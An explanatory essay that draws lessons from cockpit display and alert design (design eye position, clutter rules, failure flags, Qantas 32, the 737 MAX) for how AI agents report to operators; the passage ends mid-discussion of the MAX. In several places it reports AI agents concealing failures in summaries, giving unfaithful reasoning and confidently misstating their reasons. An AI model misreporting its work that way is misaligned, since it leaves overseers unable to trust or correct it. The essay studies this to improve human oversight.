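# Cockpit display design as a guide to how AI systems report status and uncertainty to human operators

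## What a design eye position is, and what an AI system's operator has to watch

The design eye position (DEP) is the assumed location of a pilot's eyes, from which designers lay out and measure a cockpit's displays, controls and windows. Separate rules and guidance cover how much a display shows at once and when an alert may interrupt the pilot. Together, these practices address much of the problem of telling a person what a complicated machine is doing.

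AI developers have a version of the same problem. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a browser or a command line. The operator, the person responsible for the agent while it runs, often sees the work mainly through the agent's own reports of its confidence, its actions and any anomalies. Aviation has worked on reports to operators for decades, which raises the question of how much of its practice AI developers could borrow.

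### A fixed point for the eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014) defines the design eye position (DEP) as the position from which a seated pilot gets the required combination of outside view and instrument scan. The manufacturer selects a single point for each pilot's seat. This point is normally fixed relative to the aircraft's structure and marks where the midpoint between the pilot's eyes should be in the normal seated position. It is the reference for the dimensions of the panels, controls, displays and outside view. The document is guidance, and a manufacturer may satisfy the FAA by other means, but the binding rule behind it requires that a pilot looking forward along the flight path be able to see flight, navigation and engine information plainly, with as little movement from the normal position and line of sight as practicable.

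Once the DEP is set, engineers can use geometry to work out what a pilot can see. The FAA's *Pilot Compartment View Design Considerations* (1993) gives the method for windows. The engineer measures angles from the DEP, assuming average head dimensions, with two eyes 63.6 mm apart that swivel about an axis 84 mm behind the DEP. One check assumes a landing aircraft 100 feet above the touchdown zone on a shallow descent, in visibility of 1,200 feet, with its nose turned slightly into a crosswind. From the DEP, the pilot should see a stretch of the approach or touchdown lights as long as the distance the aircraft would cover in three seconds. Engineers traditionally checked the view with what the FAA calls a "somewhat exotic camera system", but 3-D graphics or simple surveying equipment also work. The pilot must also have a clear view of the flight instruments from the same eye position, so a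 designer cannot assume one head position for the window and another for the panel.

The DEP is where the pilot's head is, and designers place displays around it at distances and angles measured from that point. Despite what its name may suggest, it is not an area of the panel reserved for the most important information. The DEP also doesn't limit how much the displays show. A designer could fill a perfectly placed screen with forty flashing symbols and still meet every measurement taken from the point. The FAA deals with quantity separately, through its guidance on clutter (an excess of symbols, colours or other information on a display) and on alerts, the signals that draw the crew's attention to an abnormal condition. That guidance is more relevant than the DEP to stopping AI agents from swamping people with text.

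The design eye position is fixed, so pilots of different heights must adjust their seats to reach it. Cockpit rules cover people from 1.58 m to 1.91 m tall (5 feet 2 inches to 6 feet 3 inches) and require manufacturers to give each of them a way to find the same eye position. Airbus' *Are You Properly Seated?*, an article for flight crews, describes the small device with red and white balls that every Airbus since the A300 has carried on the centre structure of the windshield. Before the aircraft moves, the pilot adjusts the seat forwards, backwards, up or down until a red ball hides the white one. The pilot then checks that the glareshield, the ledge above the instrument panel, does not cover the top of the displays, and sets the armrest and pedals to suit.

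A pilot who sits even slightly too low loses part of the view over the nose, which in poor visibility can hide the ground references for landing and make an aborted approach more likely. If the pilot sits slightly too high, the glareshield may cover the upper part of the flight displays. Either error can distort the pilot's sense of the descent angle. Tired pilots tend to slump on long flights, and Airbus recommends that they readjust before the approach. In cruise, where eye level matters less, pilots commonly move away from the design eye position for comfort. The international pilots' federation IFALPA asks, in *Flight deck design*, for seat reference marks so that crews can easily find their correct position again in any aircraft of a given type.

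The operator of an AI agent has no equivalent of the design eye position. They may be reading every line, glancing at the screen between meetings, or away from it entirely, and the agent's designer cannot know in advance which.

### What an agent puts in front of its operator

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change how a company's online shop handles expired payment cards. The agent searches the company's software, edits several files, runs some tests and stops. Along the way it produces:

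- written reasoning, or chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action, here perhaps several pages on which files handle payments
- a plan, listing the changes it intends to make
- tool calls, such as commands to open a file, replace some lines or run the tests
- results, which include file contents, error messages and test outcomes
- a closing summary of what it changed and why

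Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add the agent's exchanges with other software modules. They describe the whole stream as dense, long and fast, and scattered across components that can change or disappear before anyone reviews them. Many agents also stop to ask for permission, and repeated requests can lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

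The developer doesn't need most of this, but does need to know how sure the agent is that the change is right, what it has done (including to files that nobody mentioned), and what has gone wrong. Each of these is surprisingly hard to get from the list above. Test results come closest to an instrument reading, but they cover only what the tests check. The summary is the easiest item to read, but the agent wrote it, and Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents' reports concealed failures. The written reasoning may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not reflect what drove the agent's decisions, even though it looks like a direct view of them.

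For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, nearly all several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, and when they did look at logs or reasoning, they skimmed. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an abnormally long run. After a run, several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, so they could check the plan instead of the code. Others relied on passing tests. One developer said the agent was wrong about its own reasons about a tenth of the time, and was so confident that there was no way to tell when.

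Not all the developers were so relaxed. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where little was at stake. Skimming may have been sensible, since these developers had already broken their work into small tasks that were quick to run and fairly easy to check. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. Dhanorkar and colleagues say that longer and more complex tasks need separate study.

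A survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much autonomy a coding agent has, gives some idea of what operators prefer. The most common worry, shared by 13 users, was subtle bugs that pass review. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the software. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, but it makes sense that people who worry about missing something would still not want to see everything the agent does.

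Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs have agents display their processing in the agents' own terms, when the design should start from what a person can follow. That is the strongest reason to take the design eye position seriously for AI systems, because a cockpit designer has to settle where the pilot's eyes are before placing anything.

### Why watching is harder than it looks

Research on automation describes two problems that can affect a human operator. One is losing situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. The developer with the payment cards could lose situation awareness by looking away for twenty minutes while the agent rearranges the code, and then show automation bias by approving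 a summary that sounds reasonable.

Unfamiliar work makes the second more likely. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line before release and said "they looked legit". The lines may have been fine, but reading every line does not help much if the reader is too new to the language to recognise a bad one.

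The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of jobs, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. The central irony is therefore that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be.

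Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and will have to act when something unusual is already wrong. Someone who must take over suddenly has also had no time to learn the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a change as small as a font size took quite a while, because a coding agent had written the code and the developer first had to understand it.

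Monitoring fails for a different reason. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms are broken. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called the monitor's job "an impossible task" because the company installed the computer to make certain decisions better than a person can, so the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

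Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge also advised that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A further suggestion was that a display can help by showing the target value beside the actual one. This is hard to apply to the payment-card example. A boiler has a correct temperature, but an agent can rewrite a payment system in many acceptable ways, so there is often no single right answer to show beside the agent's.

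It is partly an open question how far the ironies apply to AI agents. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) holds that Bainbridge's warnings remain pertinent and adds five more, including the difficulty of understanding an AI system and of seeing its limits. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. That is a good reply about workload, but the evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is thinner and rests in part on self-reports and early studies. The case for better reports does not depend on such damage, because even a fully skilled developer cannot judge what the agent has hidden, or find one error message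 in several hundred lines of output.

Cockpit practice may help with some parts of reporting to an operator more than others. The DEP addresses where information should appear so that the operator finds it without searching. Cockpit guidance on clutter and alerting covers how much should appear, and when. A separate question is whether the operator can trust what appears. An altimeter takes its reading from a pressure sensor, and a technician can test it against a known pressure. An agent's closing summary comes from the same model that did the work. If the summary is wrong but reads well, it fits what the FAA calls misleading information, which is incorrect information that the crew does not detect because it looks correct and credible in the circumstances.

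## How airliner display rules decide what a pilot sees

*Electronic Flight Displays* (AC 25-11B), the FAA circular that defines the design eye position, is mostly a long list of recommendations, but a designer can also follow it as a method. The designer decides what each display is for, gives the most important information a fixed place near the pilot's line of sight, works out what can stay hidden until the pilot needs it, and plans what the pilot will see when data are missing or wrong.

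A display's purpose is easy to define too vaguely. The FAA does not accept "situation awareness" on its own as a purpose, and expects the manufacturer to say what kind of awareness the display will provide. It also suggests asking what assessments, decisions or actions the crew will base on the display, and what other information they will use with it. Manufacturers should also write down a general display philosophy, including when pilots must fetch information themselves, when it appears automatically, and when and why the system prompts them to confirm an action.

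Much of what the coding agent produces in the payment-card example would be hard to justify at this stage. Several pages of reasoning about which files handle payments might help the developer decide whether the agent has understood the task. But a two-sentence statement of how the agent has interpreted the task would probably help more, and the developer would be more likely to read it.

### Where the eyes can reach

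The primary field of view is the area a person at the design eye position can see sharply by moving only the eyes. In the FAA's example for displays on the instrument panel, the normal line of sight slopes 15° below the horizontal. The optimum zone extends 15° above and below that line, from the horizontal to 30° below it. The maximum zone extends 40° above the line of sight and 20° below it, from 25° above the horizontal to 35° below.

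To convert an angle into a distance on the panel, multiply the viewing distance by the tangent of the angle. For a panel 75 cm from the eyes and square to the line of sight:

75 cm × tan 15° ≈ 20 cm

The optimum zone therefore extends about 20 cm above and below the centre of view. The maximum limits are roughly 63 cm above the centre and 27 cm below. Real cockpit panels tilt and curve away from the pilot, so their figures would differ somewhat.

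A laptop screen is usually about 20 cm tall, and all of it fits easily inside the optimum zone when viewed from 75 cm. Viewing angle therefore hardly constrains the design of an AI agent's interface. An error message scrolled off the top of the window is a bigger problem than one 20° from the line of sight.

The primary field of view is also much larger than the area a person sees in detail at any one moment. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees, which is less than 3 cm at this distance, so the eyes have to move to take in the rest. A pilot can read a message placed in the field without turning their head, but they may not look at it.

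The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field-of-View* (2013), a compilation of FAA rules and guidance, shows that designers use this space for the main warning and caution lights, warnings that need an immediate response, and notices that a navigation system has failed. Guidance for light aircraft allows some notices to be as far as 35° away, subject to a pilot evaluation, if a distinctive sound accompanies them or a master warning or caution light comes on within 15°. An added signal can therefore make up for a poor position, which is useful for AI agents because their operators may be in another room.

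### The Basic T

The four readings with the highest priority for space in front of the pilot are attitude (the aircraft's pitch and bank relative to the horizon), airspeed, altitude and heading. Regulations fix their arrangement, which pilots call the Basic T. On the main panel, attitude goes at the top centre, with airspeed immediately to its left, altitude immediately to its right and heading directly below. All four stay on display continuously in normal conditions, and the designer centres the attitude display on the pilot's forward view, as measured from the design eye position.

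Smaller items follow the same arrangement. Reference speeds go on the airspeed side, and the barometric setting and rate of climb go on the altitude side. Engine readings have their own convention, typically one column per engine, with the same reading in each row and the most important reading at the top. A pilot can spot an unhealthy engine by looking along a row for the value that differs.

According to the FAA, the position of a message or symbol conveys meaning, and pilots may respond more slowly or misread a display if positions vary. The FAA does not require the words "knots" or "feet" on the main airspeed and altitude scales, as long as the readings remain clear. A pilot who sees 250 to the left of the attitude display knows from its position that it is a speed.

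If a screen fails, the system may compress the essential readings onto another, but they should keep the same colours and relative positions. A manufacturer that wants a different arrangement from the Basic T normally needs well-founded research or relevant service experience to support it. This makes the layout slow to change, which frustrates anyone with a better idea but is very helpful for pilots who move between aircraft.

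An agent's written output has no fixed layout like this. "Two tests failed" might appear in the third line of one report and the three-hundredth of the next, worded differently each time. A fixed panel would improve this, with one place for test results, one for files changed and one for anything the agent did outside the task.

The AI equivalent of the four readings is harder to identify. Every aircraft has an airspeed and an altitude on every flight, but an agent may repair software in the morning and book hotels in the afternoon. A panel for one kind of work seems achievable, but a universal panel may have to use broad headings such as actions and anomalies, which give the operator less information.

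### What the display can leave out

Too much information, even if well placed, makes a display slower to interpret and can distract the crew from what they need to fly the aircraft. Designers should include a graphic only if it adds useful information, saves the pilot time or makes a mistake less likely. The FAA also considers it good practice to use no more than six colours for coding, and advises limiting blinking because too much of it stops attracting attention.

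If an aircraft ends up at an unusual angle, the attitude display may automatically de-clutter, removing everything except what the pilot needs to recover. For the required flight instruments, the FAA says in an undated draft amendment, Change 1, that de-cluttering should not remove failure messages, flags or alerts about disagreeing instruments from the main flight display while the reading they refer to remains there.

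The FAA does not appear to have adopted the draft. In December 2025 it listed the 2014 circular as active and showed no changes to it, though it may have acted since then. The FAA's record for an older circular, *Installation of Electronic Display in Part 23 Airplanes* (2005), lists a change made in 2009, so the lack of a listed change to the 2014 circular is some evidence that the draft was not adopted.

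The principle is a good one for AI summaries, whether or not it was adopted. A summary is a decluttered report, and qualifications are the easiest things to cut. If the coding agent reports in its summary that the payment tests passed, it should also report that it skipped two of them.

Outside emergencies, the main tool for controlling clutter is the choice between full-time display, where information is always visible, and part-time display, where it appears only when the pilot needs or requests it. Anything the crew must monitor continuously has to be full-time. For a reading that regulations require but that pilots need only in some phases of flight, the manufacturer must show that a part-time version works as well as a permanent one. The FAA gives these criteria:

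- Safe flight does not require the reading to be visible throughout all normal phases of flight.
- It appears automatically in phases that require it, when its value is abnormal, and when it would be relevant to a failure.
- The crew can call it up manually without disturbing other required information.
- If it fails to appear when it should, the consequences still satisfy the safety regulations.
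- Its appearance does not create unacceptable clutter, even if several items appear at once.
- If the crew might not notice that it has appeared, an alert accompanies it.

N2, the speed of one engine rotor, shows how a reading can move from full-time to part-time display. It once had its own dial, which pilots used when starting the engine, sometimes when setting power, and to check that the rotor stayed within its limits. Then digital engine controls began monitoring and limiting the speed automatically, maintenance programmes began to detect engine wear, and newer displays could bring up the reading when something was abnormal. Designers no longer needed to show N2 permanently because other equipment had taken over the jobs that pilots used the reading for.

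That history is a useful warning for AI developers, who may be tempted to hide an agent's activity simply because there is a lot of it. Test results could probably be part-time, with the interface showing only the tests that fail. The agent's interpretation of the task is much harder to hide safely. Rotor speed has a known limit that can trigger the display, but no similar measurement shows when an agent has misunderstood what "expired" means. Unless some other check catches that mistake, the information the developer needs to spot it should stay visible.

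The FAA has further rules for pop-ups, which are windows or overlays that appear automatically, for example to show nearby aircraft or high ground. A pop-up should appear in response to a condition that the designer has set in advance. It should attract attention with as little disruption as possible, and it should not cover information that the crew needs for the current task. If several are due at once, the system should put the most critical first. (Alerts have a more elaborate ranking by urgency.)

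If the crew dismiss a pop-up, another should not appear until there is a new condition or event. This protects pilots from repeated interruptions, but a pilot who dismisses a window by reflex won't automatically be shown it again. An AI agent would break this rule if it kept repeating a warning its operator had dismissed, even if it changed the wording slightly each time. Software might have difficulty recognising that a reworded warning contains nothing new.

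Hiding information also creates a risk that the pilot will not know it exists. When the screen cannot show every waiting message, the FAA recommends indicating that more are in the queue. Pilots should also be able to recover any information that was replaced by something more important, and to do so before they need it. A change of text should not be the only cue that something has happened. Many AI interfaces rely on that cue alone, such as when a line changes from "editing files" to "running tests".

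Another recommendation is that a status message should preferably show a system's actual state, not just the position of the switch that controls it. A pilot who moves a lever to lower the landing gear needs to know whether the wheels came down. Similarly, an AI agent that has issued a command to restore a database should report whether the data were restored, which requires a separate check after the command.

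### When the data are lost or wrong

When a sensor on an airliner fails, the FAA recommends removing the bad reading or putting an X through the failed display, with a failure flag where the value would normally appear. The display should not leave an unexplained gap or, worse, keep showing the last good number. A pilot who looks for the airspeed in its usual place then sees that it is unavailable. This is another benefit of fixed positions, because people notice a blank space only if they know what belongs there.

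Prose has no fixed place for each item. If the payment-card agent could not run one of its tests, its summary may omit that test without leaving a visible gap. To notice the omission, a developer would have to remember what the summary should have contained. A fixed list of expected checks, with "not run" beside the missing one, would provide some of what the failure flag does.

Flags work only if something detects the fault. The FAA recommends checking whether important sensor values are valid, recent and within a plausible range. It also says the means of indicating a fault should be independent of whatever caused the fault. For example, the processor that produced a wrong value should not be responsible for flagging or removing it. A second processor may not be enough if it is identical to the first, since both could fail in the same way.

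This standard is hard for AI agents to meet. When an agent reviews its own work, it is checking for errors that it may have made itself. Having another copy of the same model do the review is better than nothing, particularly if the copy sees the files afresh, but both may well miss the same errors. A conventional test program is more independent, but it can check only what someone thought to test, and an agent may have written the tests too.

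Pilots can also receive an alert before anything is known to be wrong. In aviation, integrity is how far the crew can rely on information being correct. The FAA recommends an alert when displayed information no longer meets the required level of integrity, especially when it comes from a single sensor or the sources are no longer independent. Normally the captain and first officer have separate sources for their main flight readings. If both displays switch to one sensor, the two altitudes will match even when that sensor is wrong, so comparing them no longer reveals the error. Each pilot should therefore get a clear notice that they are vulnerable to misleading information.

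This kind of alert could also be useful in AI systems. An agent might report that three websites give the same hotel price, when all three copied it from one booking service. Or it might lose access to a test server and continue by reading the code alone. Either answer may still be right, but it has weaker support, and the final wording may not show that. It would help the operator to know about the lost check even if the agent's stated confidence has not changed.

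When all these defences fail, the pilot is left with misleading information, which is wrong but looks credible enough to go undetected. Under the FAA's definition, information is not misleading if a monitor catches the error and alerts the crew, or if the error is obvious. A pilot is unlikely to believe an altimeter that shows the airliner 9,000 feet underground, but might believe one that reads 400 feet too high during an approach.

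The distinction affects how reliable the equipment has to be. The FAA gives examples of how severe different display failures are, on a scale that rises from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. Several of the examples allow a comparison between losing information and getting misleading information:

| Information | If it is lost | If it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, on all primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
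| Required engine readings, on more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Navigation, for both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Vertical speed, for both pilots | Major | Major |

A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that it is not expected to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type, while a hazardous one is allowed to happen a few times across the whole fleet. The difference makes sense for attitude, because a pilot who loses the main displays can turn to the standby instrument, while a pilot who believes a false horizon may fly the aircraft into the ground. Similarly, if the engine power reading is too high during take-off, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle before anyone realises how little thrust it has.

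Misleading information is not always worse than missing information, as the row for vertical speed shows. The severity depends on what the pilot will do with it. Misleading instructions on procedures, perhaps the closest comparison to an AI system that gives advice, range from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure. Language models are unusually good at producing text that looks correct, so an AI developer who followed the FAA's approach would often prefer a model that leaves a blank to one that fills it with a plausible guess.

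### How well the practice works

The rules assume that pilots' eyes are roughly where the designer expected. Boeing's *External Vision System Pilot Head Movement Evaluation Results* (1999), a contractor report for NASA, casts some doubt on this, stating that crews "rarely sit at the design eye position". The remark appears in the report's background section without data or a citation, though people sometimes treat it as a NASA finding.

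The study was about a proposed supersonic airliner with no forward windows. Its designers wanted to know whether screens could replace the windows, since a pilot can see more by leaning towards a window but not by leaning towards a screen. Seventeen experienced pilots sat in Boeing 737 and 777 simulators, described when they would move their heads, and demonstrated the movements. The team measured the positions of their eyes using three marked lines attached to a board behind the seat.

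Most of the reported movement was on the ground, for example while taxiing. Seven of the seventeen pilots said the pilot flying should limit head movement in the air because it can cause vertigo or disorientation. Some leaned forward on a low-visibility approach even though they knew it would not let them see the runway any sooner. Boeing concluded that no critical task required pilots to lean towards the front window, and so never analysed the eye measurements. The study therefore doesn't show how far pilots usually sit from the design eye position.

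Designers can still measure from the design eye position even if pilots are seldom exactly there, because a modest error in eye position probably does not matter much for instruments. If a pilot's eyes are 5 cm too low and the panel is 75 cm away, the angle to a display changes by just under 4°, which is small compared with the 15° on either side of the optimum line of sight. The FAA also expects displays to remain readable across the normal range of head movement. Precise eye position matters more for the view over the nose and for head-up displays, which pilots can see only from a limited space called the eye box.

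A more serious problem is that pilots can miss information in plain view. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Each pilot flew a scenario of about an hour that included difficult events involving the automation. The researchers focused on modes, the settings that determine what the autopilot does, such as hold an altitude or follow a programmed descent. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

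The pilots looked at basic readings such as airspeed far more than at the mode labels. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the automation changed modes by itself. At other times they saw a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers attributed the problems partly to displays that made the automation hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of it.

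Twenty pilots in one type of aircraft are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that layout alone may not solve the reporting problem. The pilots were trained professionals, and the labels were in a fixed place in front of them. An AI agent's operator is likely to know less about the agent than a 747 pilot knows about an autopilot. The operator may see a label such as "planning" or "autonomous mode" clearly and still be unsure what the agent can do next.

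Eye-tracking shows whether people notice information, but the most important test of a better display is whether it prevents accidents. In *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board compared accidents from 2002 to 2008 among more than 8,000 single-engine piston aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. Some had electronic displays (known as "glass cockpits") and some had conventional dials. The aircraft with electronic displays had a lower overall accident rate but a higher rate of fatal accidents.

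The Board's comparison was observational, so it cannot separate the effect of the displays from the effect of how people used the aircraft, and it does not show that electronic displays caused deaths. In the accidents studied, aircraft with conventional dials were more likely to be on short training flights with two pilots on board. Those with electronic displays were more likely to be on longer personal or business trips with one pilot, and longer trips are more likely to meet bad weather. Their pilots also tended to be more experienced, which should have helped them.

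The Board found no measurable safety benefit from electronic displays, which is evidence against a large and immediate improvement. The study is much weaker evidence about AC 25-11B, which applies to airliners and came out four years later. Light aircraft have their own display guidance, and their pilots often have less training on the equipment. A company comparing teams that use a new AI dashboard with teams that don't would face the same difficulty, because the first teams to adopt it may well be the ones giving their agents the riskiest work.

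## Many alerts from one fault: Qantas flight 32 and the Boeing 737 MAX

A serious failure in an airliner often affects several systems, and each may set off its own alert. The pilots must decide which alert to deal with first and whether all the alerts have the same cause. An AI agent's operator can face a similar problem. If a coding agent loses its connection to a test server, forty payment tests may fail, and the operator may not realize from the forty error messages that there is only one fault.

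Designers can rank alerts by urgency, hold some back until a quieter moment, or replace several with one that names the cause. Naming the cause probably helps the operator most, but it is the hardest to do.

### Ranking alerts and holding them back

The binding US rule on alerts, set out in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts them by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must act on it:

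| Category | Crew awareness | Crew response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Needed, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, usually with a light and a sound. If the alerting system fails and sets off an alert that makes the aircraft harder to fly safely, the crew must have a way to suppress it. They must not be able to do this by reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is suppressed. The present rule took effect in January 2011, replacing a 1977 rule that, as the FAA noted at the time of the change, prescribed separate coloured lights.

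The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance on meeting the rule, also describes time-critical warnings, such as those for high ground ahead. These have their own spoken message or distinctive tone, because the pilot has no time to consult a list. Normally the crew should hear only one alert at a time, though a more urgent one may interrupt it.

This ranking would suit AI agents fairly well. An agent about to delete a customer database would justify a warning, a failed payment test a caution, and outdated software an advisory. Unlike an aircraft, which has to keep flying while its crew think, an agent can usually stop and wait before an irreversible step. Many conditions that would need an immediate response in the air can therefore wait a few minutes, as long as the agent does stop.

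An alert inhibit is logic that prevents an alert from appearing. The FAA recommends inhibits when an alert could dangerously distract the crew or gives them unnecessary information, or when one higher-level alert can replace several alerts about its consequences. The Airbus A380 divides each flight into 12 phases, from switching on the electrical power to five minutes after the last engine stops, and inhibits many alerts during take-off and the initial climb.

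That works because the aircraft can detect the phase of flight from readings such as its speed and the state of its engines. An agent's software can record which step of a task it has reached, but inhibiting alerts at the right times would depend on when the operator is busy, which the software usually cannot detect.

### How ECAM pairs a message with a procedure

When the ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitoring) function on an Airbus airliner detects a fault, it displays an alert and the procedure for dealing with it, and often a page showing the state of the affected system. On the A380, the most serious alerts are red with a sound, the next level is amber with a different sound, and the lowest is amber and silent.

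The pilot who is not flying reads each step of the procedure aloud, carries it out and marks it as complete. Before using some switches, both pilots must agree that they have the right one. Airbus expects crews to finish one procedure before starting the next, although a more urgent one will interrupt it. At the end, a status page lists the systems that no longer work and any new limits on the flight.

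Many AI error messages, such as "Connection refused", tell the developer that something failed but not what to do about it. Attaching a procedure would often help, but someone has to write each procedure in advance, usually for a particular failure, and the operator needs time to work through it. Both become difficult when dozens of things fail together.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after take-off, as the plane climbed through 7,000 feet, the crew heard two loud bangs. A turbine disc had burst in the No. 2 engine, the inner one on the left wing. Fragments tore through the wing and the underside of the fuselage and damaged about 650 wires, affecting the hydraulics, electrical power, fuel system, brakes and flight controls.

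The flight had five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual three. A check captain was assessing the captain, Richard de Crespigny, in a routine check, and a more senior captain was supervising the check captain. The other two were the first officer and a second officer.

The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so the start of the emergency was lost. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) therefore pieced together the alerts from other onboard data and the pilots' memories. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) gives the sequence in detail.

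ECAM first displayed an overheat warning for the No. 2 engine. The procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and monitor it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, and the 30 seconds started again. The crew decided to shut the engine down, and ECAM did not report that the engine had failed until they were doing so. They then discharged the fire extinguishers but received no confirmation that these had worked.

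Many other alerts followed. One concerned the yellow hydraulic system, which takes its power from the engines on the right wing, although all the known damage was on the left. The pilots wondered whether ECAM had broken. They checked the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed the problem for some time, and decided to follow the procedures as displayed.

Some alerts gave the crew no new information. A notice of low oil in the No. 2 engine kept returning. When the fuel management system reset, ECAM again displayed fuel procedures the crew had already completed. At one point the fuel page stayed on the screen for eight minutes while the crew tried to understand what was wrong before acting.

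The ATSB reports in its main account that the crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures, but in its detailed timeline they finished the list of messages just over 36 minutes after the first one appeared. The longer figure may include part of their later review of the aircraft's status. The crew landed an hour and 50 minutes after take-off and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody on board was hurt.

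### When the procedures could not be trusted

The crew did not follow every procedure. They declined to transfer more fuel between tanks because they were unsure what state the fuel system was in. Answering a reader's question, de Crespigny (2012), in *QF32 Book*, wrote that many of the checklists were correct and many were wrong, because of failed sensors and faulty system logic. His first rule was never to act on a single indication, so the crew looked for confirmation from related systems. (The reader had mentioned 200 ECAM messages, a figure that did not come from the captain. Totals for this flight vary between accounts.)

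Airbus told the investigators that every message was valid because it reflected a real condition of the aircraft. This is partly compatible with the captain's view, because a message can correctly report that a fuel pump has stopped while the procedure attached to it assumes an undamaged wing. But Airbus also found that the monitoring system had recorded one electrical switch as closed when it had opened, and planned a software change to fix this.

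De Crespigny suggests in *Technical Lessons from QF32* that some equipment could not distinguish a broken wire from a reading of zero, so bad data produced bad checklists. He thinks this odd behaviour was unavoidable in the circumstances. Bad data is also a problem for AI systems that report to operators, because a clear, well-ranked procedure can make a false reading more persuasive.

In his book about the flight, de Crespigny says he simplified the problem when he stopped trying to track everything that had failed and asked what still worked, as if he were building a small Cessna from the remaining parts. He has since proposed a "LAND ASAP" button based on the same logic, which would show only the minimum instructions for landing the aircraft. He also wanted a more modest change, a count of the checklists still to come, which the newer Airbus A350 already has.

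His approach seems well suited to AI agents. A developer facing forty errors might benefit most from learning that the live shop is unaffected, the customer data are intact and yesterday's version of the code is still available. The agent would need to check each of these before reporting it.

The crew also got useful information from outside ECAM. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. A passenger who was a Qantas pilot showed him a fuel leak on the seat-back screen, which was displaying the view from a tail camera.

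Having five pilots made this easier, though perhaps less than one would expect. The ATSB judged that the captain and first officer would probably have managed similarly without the other three, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. In Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016), de Crespigny says any Qantas crew would have succeeded. Having time may have mattered more than having extra pilots. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew could circle near the airport while they worked.

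### One false reading on the 737 MAX

Two crews on the Boeing 737 MAX had much less time. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), draws on the preliminary accident reports and traces the alerts on both flights to a single kind of fault.

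The 737 MAX has two sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference reached about 59°.

The false reading set off the stall warning, which shakes the captain's control column. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's, which triggered two more alerts, IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE. Each alert described a real effect, but none indicated that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed.

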